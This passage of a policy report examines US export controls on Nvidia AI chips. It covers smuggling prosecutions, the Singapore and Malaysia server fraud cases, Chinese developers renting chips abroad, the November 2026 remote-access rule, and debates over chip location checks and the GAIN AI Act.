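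Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since given supporters another argument, probably without meaning to. Oreskovic reports that Huang defended the company before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 by saying that Nvidia finds diversion hard to control because chips probably leak from its "customer's customer's customer". If Nvidia cannot see that far down the chain of sales, the case for getting the information from the chip itself becomes stronger.

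### Do the arrests show that enforcement works?

An opponent of new requirements can draw the opposite conclusion from the same prosecutions. Lying on export papers is already a crime, and each export control violation carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Investigators found their suspects without any signal from a chip. They stopped half of the exports in the Florida case. In Operation Gatekeeper, they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and the government described the network as "shut down". On this view, BIS needs more agents, and a new duty on every lawful buyer would be a poor way to catch a few criminals.

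The argument is reasonable but limited. Arrests also deter people in a way that location checks do not, because a check can only show that a chip is in Shenzhen. Someone still has to investigate, and the countries where investigators lose track of the chips may not help. Even with perfect location data, the United States would need prosecutors to act on it.

Prosecutions are weak evidence of how much smuggling occurs, because prosecutors see only the schemes that failed. If they charge five groups, there may have been six or sixty, and arrests could rise because enforcement has improved or because smuggling has increased. The cases do suggest that detection is slow. ALX allegedly operated from October 2022 until July 2025. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, at least 21 months before the arrest. Hsu's exports ran for about seven months, and the government announced no charges until more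 than half a year after they had stopped. By then the buyers could have been using the chips for a long time.

Slow detection does not prove that smuggling is widespread, because white-collar investigations often take years and agents may let a scheme continue while they identify everyone involved. The smugglers who were caught may also have been unusually careless, in which case the others would be harder to find by any method, including a location check. Outside researchers' estimates of total smuggling vary widely, and both sides choose the ones that suit them.

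Location checks would help settle this disagreement. If Nvidia had every exported chip report its location, Commerce could see what share were in the wrong country or had stopped reporting. It would have to allow for broken chips and data centres that stay off the internet. The remaining share might be large enough to justify much stricter rules, or small enough to show that the opponents had been right about the existing rules.

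## What happened in the Singapore and Malaysia cases?

In four of the five main American smuggling cases, the alleged route ran through Southeast Asia. Singapore and Malaysia began their own investigations in early 2025. By November 2026, Singapore had charged five people over servers that may have held Nvidia chips. Malaysia had introduced an export permit and was still checking whether chips had left the country illegally. Neither government has said publicly where the servers in the Singapore case ended up. A location check could probably have shown whether they went to China, but the main US response has been to require export licences for the whole region.

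### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore police carried out raids on 26 February 2025 and the next day charged two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, and a Chinese national, Li Ming, with fraud, according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025). Two weeks later, prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million, as The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025) reports.

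On 3 March, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said that the American companies Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to firms in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there. About their contents, he said only that they "may contain Nvidia chips", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

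The fraud charges concern what the defendants told their suppliers. Wei, Woon and a colleague, Jenny Lim, were senior officers of three related companies, the Aperia Group. Between November 2023 and February 2025 they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Li allegedly told Super Micro that another company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. He also allegedly claimed to be an employee of that company, which police say he controlled.

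| Date | Defendants | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Wei, Woon and Li | Fraud against server suppliers |
| April 2026 | Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer | Conspiracy with Wei and Woon |
| July 2026 | The same four people, the three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | Further fraud by all; money laundering by Wei, Woon and Lim; fraudulent trading by Li |
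| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, an officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Money laundering through the purchase of 917 servers |

When police charged Lim, they had been investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Shi's two companies allegedly bought the 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), which suggests that Aperia was reselling machines it had promised to use. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes the 41 charges against Shi as concerning money laundering by the two companies. Police treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

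Middlemen could apparently earn a great deal. Police allege that Wei put about S$38 million (roughly US$29 million) of criminal proceeds towards a house valued at S$55 million, and they have barred its sale.

None of these charges alleges that anyone breached US export controls or that chips reached China. Moving the servers from Singapore to Malaysia may itself have been legal, since shipping them to either country did not generally require a US licence at the time. Shanmugam said the case was unrelated to speculation about evading US controls. When a reporter asked whether any chips had gone to DeepSeek, he said only that there was "some basis" for assuming the servers had left Malaysia. The case is therefore good evidence that buyers lied to American suppliers, but much weaker evidence that chips were smuggled to China.

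The prosecution has moved slowly. None of the first four defendants had entered a plea by 1 July 2026, sixteen months after the first charges, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026). Police were still adding defendants in November.

### Billed sales and shipped chips

Much of the American suspicion of Singapore came from its 22% share of Nvidia's revenue, which was easy to mistake for the share of Nvidia's chips that arrived there.

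The 22% figure covers sales billed to Singapore. If a multinational company bought servers through a Singapore office and had them delivered to a data centre in Japan, Nvidia would record a sale to Singapore even though no chip had entered the country. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue, according to AsiaOne. If his figure and the 22% cover similar periods, less than 5% of the amount Nvidia billed to Singapore was for goods delivered there.

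Tan's answer corrected the misreading but did not settle whether smuggling was taking place. One per cent of Nvidia's revenue was more than $1 billion a year by then, which could include a $390 million fraud. Nvidia's accounts might not list the servers in the criminal case under Singapore, because Nvidia sells chips to server makers such as Dell, and Dell sells the finished machines. Ordering in one country and taking delivery in another simplifies ordinary business, but it also makes shipments easier to hide, because no single customs agency sees the whole transaction.

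### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) said in March 2025 that it was looking into the alleged shipments from Singapore, according to The Star's *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025). Police opened their own investigation in April, after US allegations that buyers were diverting chips through Malaysia. They wanted to know whether smugglers were using the country as a transit point and whether local companies were acting for them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

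On 14 July 2025, MITI announced that, effective immediately, anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country would need a permit. The rule also requires people to notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse an item, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025).

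The rule's legal basis is narrower than the announcement implied. MITI used a "catch-all" section of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, which covers goods that are not on the country's control list. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* says the section applies when someone knows or reasonably believes that the goods may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and the Malaysian firm Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes its purpose similarly. A defendant who had sent chips to a Chinese chatbot company could argue that the section did not apply. The duty to give notice also depends on people reporting their own suspicions, which smugglers will not do.

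MITI presented the rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its Strategic Items List, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*. Listing them would be an improvement because the ministry would no longer have to rely on a section about suspected misuse.

Enforcement since then has been hard to see from outside. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, so MITI has no licensing record of imports to compare with exports. In November 2026, sixteen months after the permit rule took effect, the ministry was still asking customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether lawfully (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). On 19 November, a deputy minister promised parliament a review of shipments, with help from customs and enforcement agencies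 (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

Ministers also gave different impressions of how actively Malaysia was investigating. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the local arm of Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Nvidia scandal, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" against it and no foreign government had formally requested an investigation. Three days later his ministry said it had never cleared the company, according to The Star's *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix* (2026). The home minister then disclosed the April 2025 police investigation. These statements can all be true, since police could investigate the general allegations without treating the company as a suspect. But a government that waits for a foreign request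 before examining a particular company is unlikely to catch many smugglers early.

### US limits on Malaysia and Thailand

Reports in early July 2025 suggested that the United States was considering limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia announced its permit rule about a week later (Chee 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*). It may have hoped to make the American limits unnecessary, though the timing is the only evidence for this.

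The administration did not impose the limits that year. On 16 November 2026, as President Trump left on a trip that included China, it announced a rule that went further than the reported plan. The rule requires licences for Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil as well as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The new rule has a different main target from Malaysia's permit. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) emphasises the rule's scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes it as closing a loophole used by Chinese companies. Malaysia's permit covers only chips that leave the country. Even strict enforcement could not have addressed American concerns about Chinese companies renting chips inside Malaysia, so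 it probably would not have spared the country from the new rule.

### How the two governments see it

Singapore disputes that it was a willing channel to China. Shanmugam stressed that the 2025 investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, not an American request. He also said that the servers went from Singapore to "a country other than China". That was accurate but not very reassuring, because he himself suspected that Malaysia was not their final destination.

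Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it expects companies to take those controls into account and acts against those that evade them through fraud. This is why the charges are about false statements. A company that openly declared it was sending chips to China might therefore break US law without breaking Singapore's.

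By late 2026 Singapore had its own complaint about cooperation. Its police wanted information from Super Micro to check what buyers had declared, but the company gave only limited help. Singapore asked the US authorities to intervene in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, with little result. American prosecutors may have been protecting their own investigation of Super Micro's co-founder, but Singapore was still complaining eight months after they charged him in March 2026. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the Justice Department referred questions about cooperation to its announcement of the co-founder's case, and that the FBI did not reply.

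Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country. He said neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about it, but Malaysia would cooperate. But Shanmugam had said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia where the servers went. Anwar may have been referring only to Megaspeed, or may not have counted requests between police forces. Either way, the two countries do not seem to have been working closely together.

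Malaysia has a lot to lose from both smuggling and tighter controls. Data centres accounted for 43.9% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for new data centres had stalled while lenders waited for Washington to explain its plans. After the rule came out, Johari asked the United States to clarify it and promised to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson again called the country a "trusted international business hub".

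Both governments have talked mainly about declarations, permits and licences, so their views on tracking features mostly have to be inferred. In March 2025 a reporter asked Shanmugam whether Singapore would tighten its rules on moving chips. He replied that the laws were adequate and enforcement was the difficulty, though he did not rule out changes. A location check would help with enforcement, and Malaysia might well prefer one to a slow licensing process. But the data would go first to an American company or agency, and after more than a year of unanswered requests, Singapore has good reason to doubt that Washington would share it.

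### What the cases added to the US debate

Members of Congress and Nvidia already suspected intermediaries in Southeast Asia before the Singapore arrests. Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in the region still had their servers, according to a December 2024 report by The Information cited in Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). The prosecution attached names and a dollar figure to these suspicions. It also shifted attention from buyers in China, whom US officials could not reach, to resellers in friendly countries, whom US rules could affect.

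The Chip Security Act came about ten weeks after the first charges. The Singapore case fit complaints by the Act's sponsors about shell companies, but so did other reports at the time. The case was also not a powerful focusing event, because the public could not see any harm and nobody had shown that a Chinese buyer received the servers.

A location check could have helped with part of the case. It might have missed the short trip from Singapore to Malaysia, the only journey that investigators have established. But it could have shown whether the chips later went to China, a question Shanmugam could not answer. It would not have exposed the alleged lie about the end user if Aperia's customers had kept the servers in Malaysia. The requirement in the act's original version to report a "wrong user", or a record of each chip's owner, would have been more useful for that.

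Shanmugam gave supporters of chip tracking their best argument when he said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and that no country could deal with such a chain alone. A signal from the chip would not depend on a foreign police force responding to a request. Opponents can reply that Super Micro, in the United States, had some of the missing information, and that American officials could have helped Singapore get it without new technology. That is a fair criticism of how those officials handled the case, but it does less to answer the wider problem, because an American supplier's records show where a buyer said the servers would go, and in this case the buyers allegedly lied.

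## Are Chinese companies training leading models on US chips abroad?

Chinese companies have very probably trained leading models on Nvidia chips in other Asian countries, and until November 2026 US law mostly allowed it. Newspapers described several such arrangements in 2025, relying largely on unnamed sources. Better evidence came in November 2026, when the United States restricted the practice and Chinese companies complained publicly. As far as anyone has shown, the chips in these accounts were where their sellers had said they would be, so a location check would not have flagged them. The reports therefore support rules about customers more than they support the Chip Security Act.

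### The reports of 2025

The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times published the four most detailed accounts.

| Report | Chinese company | Place | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, June | Unnamed | Malaysia | About 300 Nvidia servers |
| Wall Street Journal, November | INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips |
| Financial Times, November | Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia | No count |
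| Financial Times, December | Tencent | Japan | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips |

In the first case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives holding the training data for an AI model. Their employer had rented servers there. If each server had the usual eight chips, the cluster had about 2,400 chips. The engineers loaded the data, trained the model there and later took the results home. The company had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, then set up a Malaysian company with local directors.

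INF Tech, a Shanghai developer, got its chips through a longer chain of companies. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur, which has been on the US Entity List since 2023. Aivres sold them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, with INF Tech already lined up as the customer. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. It works mainly on finance and science, so its case shows that a Chinese company could rent Nvidia's best chips, but not that anyone trained a leading model on them.

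The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. This had become more common since April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China.

Tencent's chips were in an Osaka data centre run by Datasection, a marketing-data company that had become a neocloud. Japan is a close US ally, and nobody suggested that the chips would leave the country. A rule aimed only at countries with a smuggling problem would not have covered this arrangement.

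### What Chinese companies said in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, two days after the US government announced limits on remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". He said everyone would have less advanced computing power, "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China", and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data centre plans outside China.

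Lau's remarks are stronger evidence than the 2025 reports because he spoke on the record, and a company would not expect delays from losing chips it did not use. Smaller developers were in a similar position. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, calls overseas renting a "crucial workaround" for Chinese developers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. Those figures come from unnamed sources, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to Reuters.

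None of these accounts links a particular leading model to a particular cluster, so the share of Chinese training that takes place abroad is uncertain. Chan reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access through overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The institute made this forecast before the new rule.

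### DeepSeek and the banned Blackwell chips

The reports that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips are a separate matter because those chips were allegedly inside China. Nvidia has never had permission to sell Blackwell chips there, so if the reports are true, somebody broke US law.

The technology news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Smugglers had allegedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, then taken the servers apart after the suppliers had inspected them and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and thought the scheme far-fetched, but would follow up any tip.

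In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. He would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

The second report adds some support, but both relied on unnamed people and may have had the same underlying source. Nobody has published serial numbers, invoices or photographs. The allegation is unproven but plausible, given that US prosecutors have since described a very similar use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

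If the report is true, it supports location checks more strongly than any other report about Chinese developers. The chips would have stopped responding to a landmark (a computer at a known location used to check where chips are) when someone dismantled the servers that held them.

### Why location checks do not reach remote access

The chip in Osaka would pass a location check whether a Japanese carmaker or Tencent had rented it, because its secret key identifies the hardware but not the customer.

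A cloud company could instead check where its customers log in, but a customer can route its connection through another country. The engineers with the suitcases worked in Malaysia, so they did not need to log in from China and, strictly speaking, were not using remote access there. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and the trained model could go to China on a hard drive. A rule that covers such cases has to depend on who the customer is and who owns it.

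Supporters of the Chip Security Act have partly acknowledged the gap. The May 2025 bill called for a study of how to verify chips' workloads, but the June 2026 amendment dropped the study. Representative Bill Foster plans to propose operating licences in 2027, which the government could presumably deny to a data centre that served forbidden customers. Congressional leaders paired the Chip Security Act with a separate bill that restricts remote access, which would have been unnecessary if location checks could handle both problems.

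Researchers have worked out three sorts of measure that would reveal more than a chip's location.

The simplest approach needs no new hardware. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks must identify account holders, and report high-risk ones to the government. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them. It can also measure the power its servers draw and the traffic between them without reading the customer's data. Thousands of chips that run near full load for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, are probably training a large model, whereas the load from a service that answers users' questions tends to rise and fall over the day. These signs are imperfect, since a customer could disguise a job or split it between providers.

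*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting controls in a secure part of the chip. For example, a chip could stop working if nobody renewed its operating licence. Such a licence would directly affect rented chips, but it raises the same fears as remote disabling.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal is the most ambitious. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. An inspector could later take fingerprints from a sample of chips, repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. The inspector could then confirm what the chips had been doing without watching them continuously. Shavit designed the method mainly for checking compliance with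 rules on large training runs, and it would need much more engineering than a timing check.

Fingerprints and load data would not identify the company behind a job. A regulator would also need customer records that trace ownership, because a Malaysian front company with Malaysian directors looks like any other local customer.

### What the law allowed before November 2026

BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the US law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that an export happens when a good or downloadable software leaves the country, and that a customer who sends a job to a remote computer and gets the answer back receives neither.

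There were exceptions. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Federal Register rule that allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026 also required the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent "unauthorized remote access" by forbidden parties.

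On this reading, all four of the arrangements reported in 2025 were probably legal, provided the chips were not used to do work for the Chinese military or intelligence services. The government now takes a stricter view. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, describes the new limits as a "logical extension" of a licence requirement that already covered chips exported "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Malaysian cloud company bought chips because ByteDance had agreed to rent them, the government could argue that the seller had exported them for ByteDance. Morrison Foerster doubts such claims, and the bureau's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 are a good reason to agree.

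### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods within a foreign country. Lawler's bill would add remote access to that list. The department would still have to write rules before any chip rental was banned.

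The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Lawler argued that China could "access our tech through the cloud", giving it "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. The wide margin suggests that most members saw renting as a gap in the existing controls, but the bill was also easy to support because it left the difficult decisions to Commerce.

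The bill had not become law when the Nvidia scandal broke in November. Some Chinese companies feared that the scandal would help it pass, so they asked data centre operators abroad about reserving capacity, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), a blog post that summarises a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources.

Congress could also restrict remote access through the defence bill. Congressional leaders agreed to include three chip bills in it, and one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would cover remote access as well as sales. Either law would be harder to undo than a Commerce Department rule.

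### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, releasing its interim rule on 16 November 2026, less than a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. But officials were working on it before the scandal, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already described it as nearly finished. The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than the idea for it, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

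Without Lawler's bill, the department had no clear power over renting, so it attached the new duties to the supply of chips. US export law treats a change in a chip's use or user as a transfer within the country, so the rule can also cover a data centre that takes on large Chinese customers after its chips arrive.

| Who | Duty | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Get a licence first | 19 November 2026 |
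| Data centres that start serving such customers | Get a licence first | 19 November 2026 |
| Data centres that already served them | Get a licence to continue | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Suppliers of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Get a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | 19 November 2026 |

The first three duties apply worldwide and cover customers from Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. Commerce will decide applications case by case. The fourth duty targets smuggling, and BIS justifies it by saying the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The exemption for American buyers requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Commerce can add more countries,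 and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

Chip exporters and data centres must check their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Ignorance is a limited defence because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly likely. A data centre that rented 2,000 chips to a new Malaysian company with an offshore parent and no obvious business would struggle to claim it had no reason to ask questions.

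The threshold is about 760 H100s or, by the same calculation, about 330 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold. A developer willing to wait could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 without crossing it. V3's final training run took about two months on 2,048 H800s and would have taken about five months on 760. A developer could also rent several smaller clusters for experiments, provided that the data centres were not linked. Leading models now generally need far more computing power than V3 did, so the rule should still slow the largest runs.

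The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shops and social media apps show their users, could be a larger gap. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, clearly needs such systems. The chips that select videos can also train language models, and usage reporting might reveal a switch from one job to the other, while a location check or a list of customers would not. Detecting such a switch is the clearest practical use for usage reporting under the new rule, and it makes the loss of workload verification from the Chip Security Act more serious.

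BIS also has less power over chips that data centres already have than over new shipments. Under the rule, a data centre that serves Chinese customers without a licence after the 90 days faces "future export restrictions". This gives a neocloud a strong reason to comply if it wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less reason if it is content with its present machines, although BIS could also put it on the Entity List. Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without fully overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the department's legal position if a data centre challenged the rule in court.

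Location checks could help enforce part of the new system. Before November, a chip sent to Malaysia often had no approved site to check its location against. Now many shipments will need a licence, and a check that found a chip in China would show that the buyer had broken the licence's terms. Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips legally will also have more reason to smuggle them.

The delay at Z.AI suggests that the rule had some effect within weeks, even before the deadline for existing data centres. The United States could cut off some of the computing power that Chinese developers used abroad more easily than chips inside China, because the developers were renting it. It has no comparable way to take back a smuggled chip in Inner Mongolia, and it cannot recover the models that the developers had already trained abroad.

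## Why did the events of 2025 not produce a requirement?

The limits on remote access came in November 2026, almost two years after DeepSeek released R1. US policy on chip sales mostly loosened during 2025. By December 2025, Americans had learned about DeepSeek's chips, a server fraud in Singapore and three smuggling cases. Yet Congress had not passed a location requirement, and President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip than the one his administration had restricted in April.

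The evidence points mainly to the White House, which wanted to sell chips to China for trade and commercial reasons. Republican leaders in Congress did not override it. This explains the looser limits on chip sales well, but only partly explains why no requirement passed, because the Chip Security Act did not get far enough in 2025 to need blocking.

### The H20 goes back on sale

The H20 restriction of April 2025 soon became part of a trade dispute. China had answered Trump's tariffs by stopping exports of rare earths, the metals used in many powerful magnets. The two governments held talks in Geneva in May and London in June. At a Senate hearing in June, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent whether chips were part of the bargain. "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," Bessent replied, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).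 He cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was being strict.

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences to sell the H20 again. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters the next day, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. Bessent now described the restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The July statements are more believable than the June denial because two cabinet members gave the same account even though it invited criticism. But the account also made a reversal look planned, so they may have exaggerated how deliberate the policy was.

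Lutnick and Bessent also gave commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) reports that Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" and that Bessent wanted to stop Huawei from setting the standard in emerging markets. The August revenue-sharing agreement also covered AMD's MI308 chip. Bessent said the money from the agreement would help pay down the national debt, according to Fortune (2025).

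Some lawmakers objected to the principle of trading away export controls. In late July, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) published a letter to Lutnick arguing that doing so "undermines their core purpose: safeguarding U.S. national security".

### Two announcements on 8 December

Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that some White House officials saw this as a win for Nvidia's Chinese competitors and decided the United States needed to offer something better. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the US government. He said he had informed President Xi Jinping, who had responded favourably.

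The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas held a press conference to announce the seizure of chips in Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted smugglers who dealt partly in H200s. The president was about to make those chips legal for some Chinese buyers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025) lists a senior export enforcement agent from BIS among the participants in the announcement.

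The approval of H200 sales to China probably clashed with the Justice Department's smuggling case by an accident of timing. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that Trump had discussed the decision with advisers for weeks. But the case, a large one that the department had been building for months, did not stop the White House from easing sales of the smuggled product.

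DeepSeek may even have helped the case for selling chips to China. Some White House officials believed that the restrictions had more or less failed, and Albergotti points to strong models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and to Huawei's progress in hardware. On the day of the H200 announcement, Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether Beijing would allow purchases. Two months later, despite the change in policy, Nvidia had still sold no H200s in China.

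### What the GAIN AI Act would have done

Congress had a chance to limit these sales through the defence bill. On 2 September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Before BIS could license a sale to China, the seller would have had to certify that it had:

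- published the price and quantity, and given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms;
- given preference to any American who asked;
- no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, and no reason to expect the sale to cause one;
- not offered foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

BIS would have had to refuse any application without the certificate. The same conditions would have applied to other countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and to any country that the director of national intelligence judged to be hosting, or planning to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities.

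The act defined advanced chips by memory speed as well as computing power, so it would have covered chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under earlier limits. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that this would restrict chips that posed no threat to national security. The sponsors disagreed, and they also included a non-binding declaration that Commerce should refuse licences for any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's score. This contradicted the policy of allowing H200 exports that Trump announced in December, since the H200 uses the same processor as the H100.

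The act would have amounted to a ban only if chips were scarce. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes it as a right of first refusal, and says chipmakers could still have exported chips that Americans did not want. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that "everything is sold out". If that was true, the backlog condition alone would have blocked most sales to China. Nvidia later distinguished chip sales from cloud rentals, and told Congress that the act was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. If Nvidia was right, the certificate would have been mainly paperwork, which makes it harder to explain why the company opposed the act so strongly.

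The act had no provision for checking a chip's location, so it would not have been a chip governance requirement. Its failure is only indirect evidence of how Congress would have treated one.

### How Nvidia and the White House stopped it

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act by late September, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed it in October anyway, as part of a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes as "noncontroversial." The White House's opposition had already made that label inaccurate. Because senators approved the package as a whole, its passage is weak evidence of how many would have voted for the act against the president's wishes.

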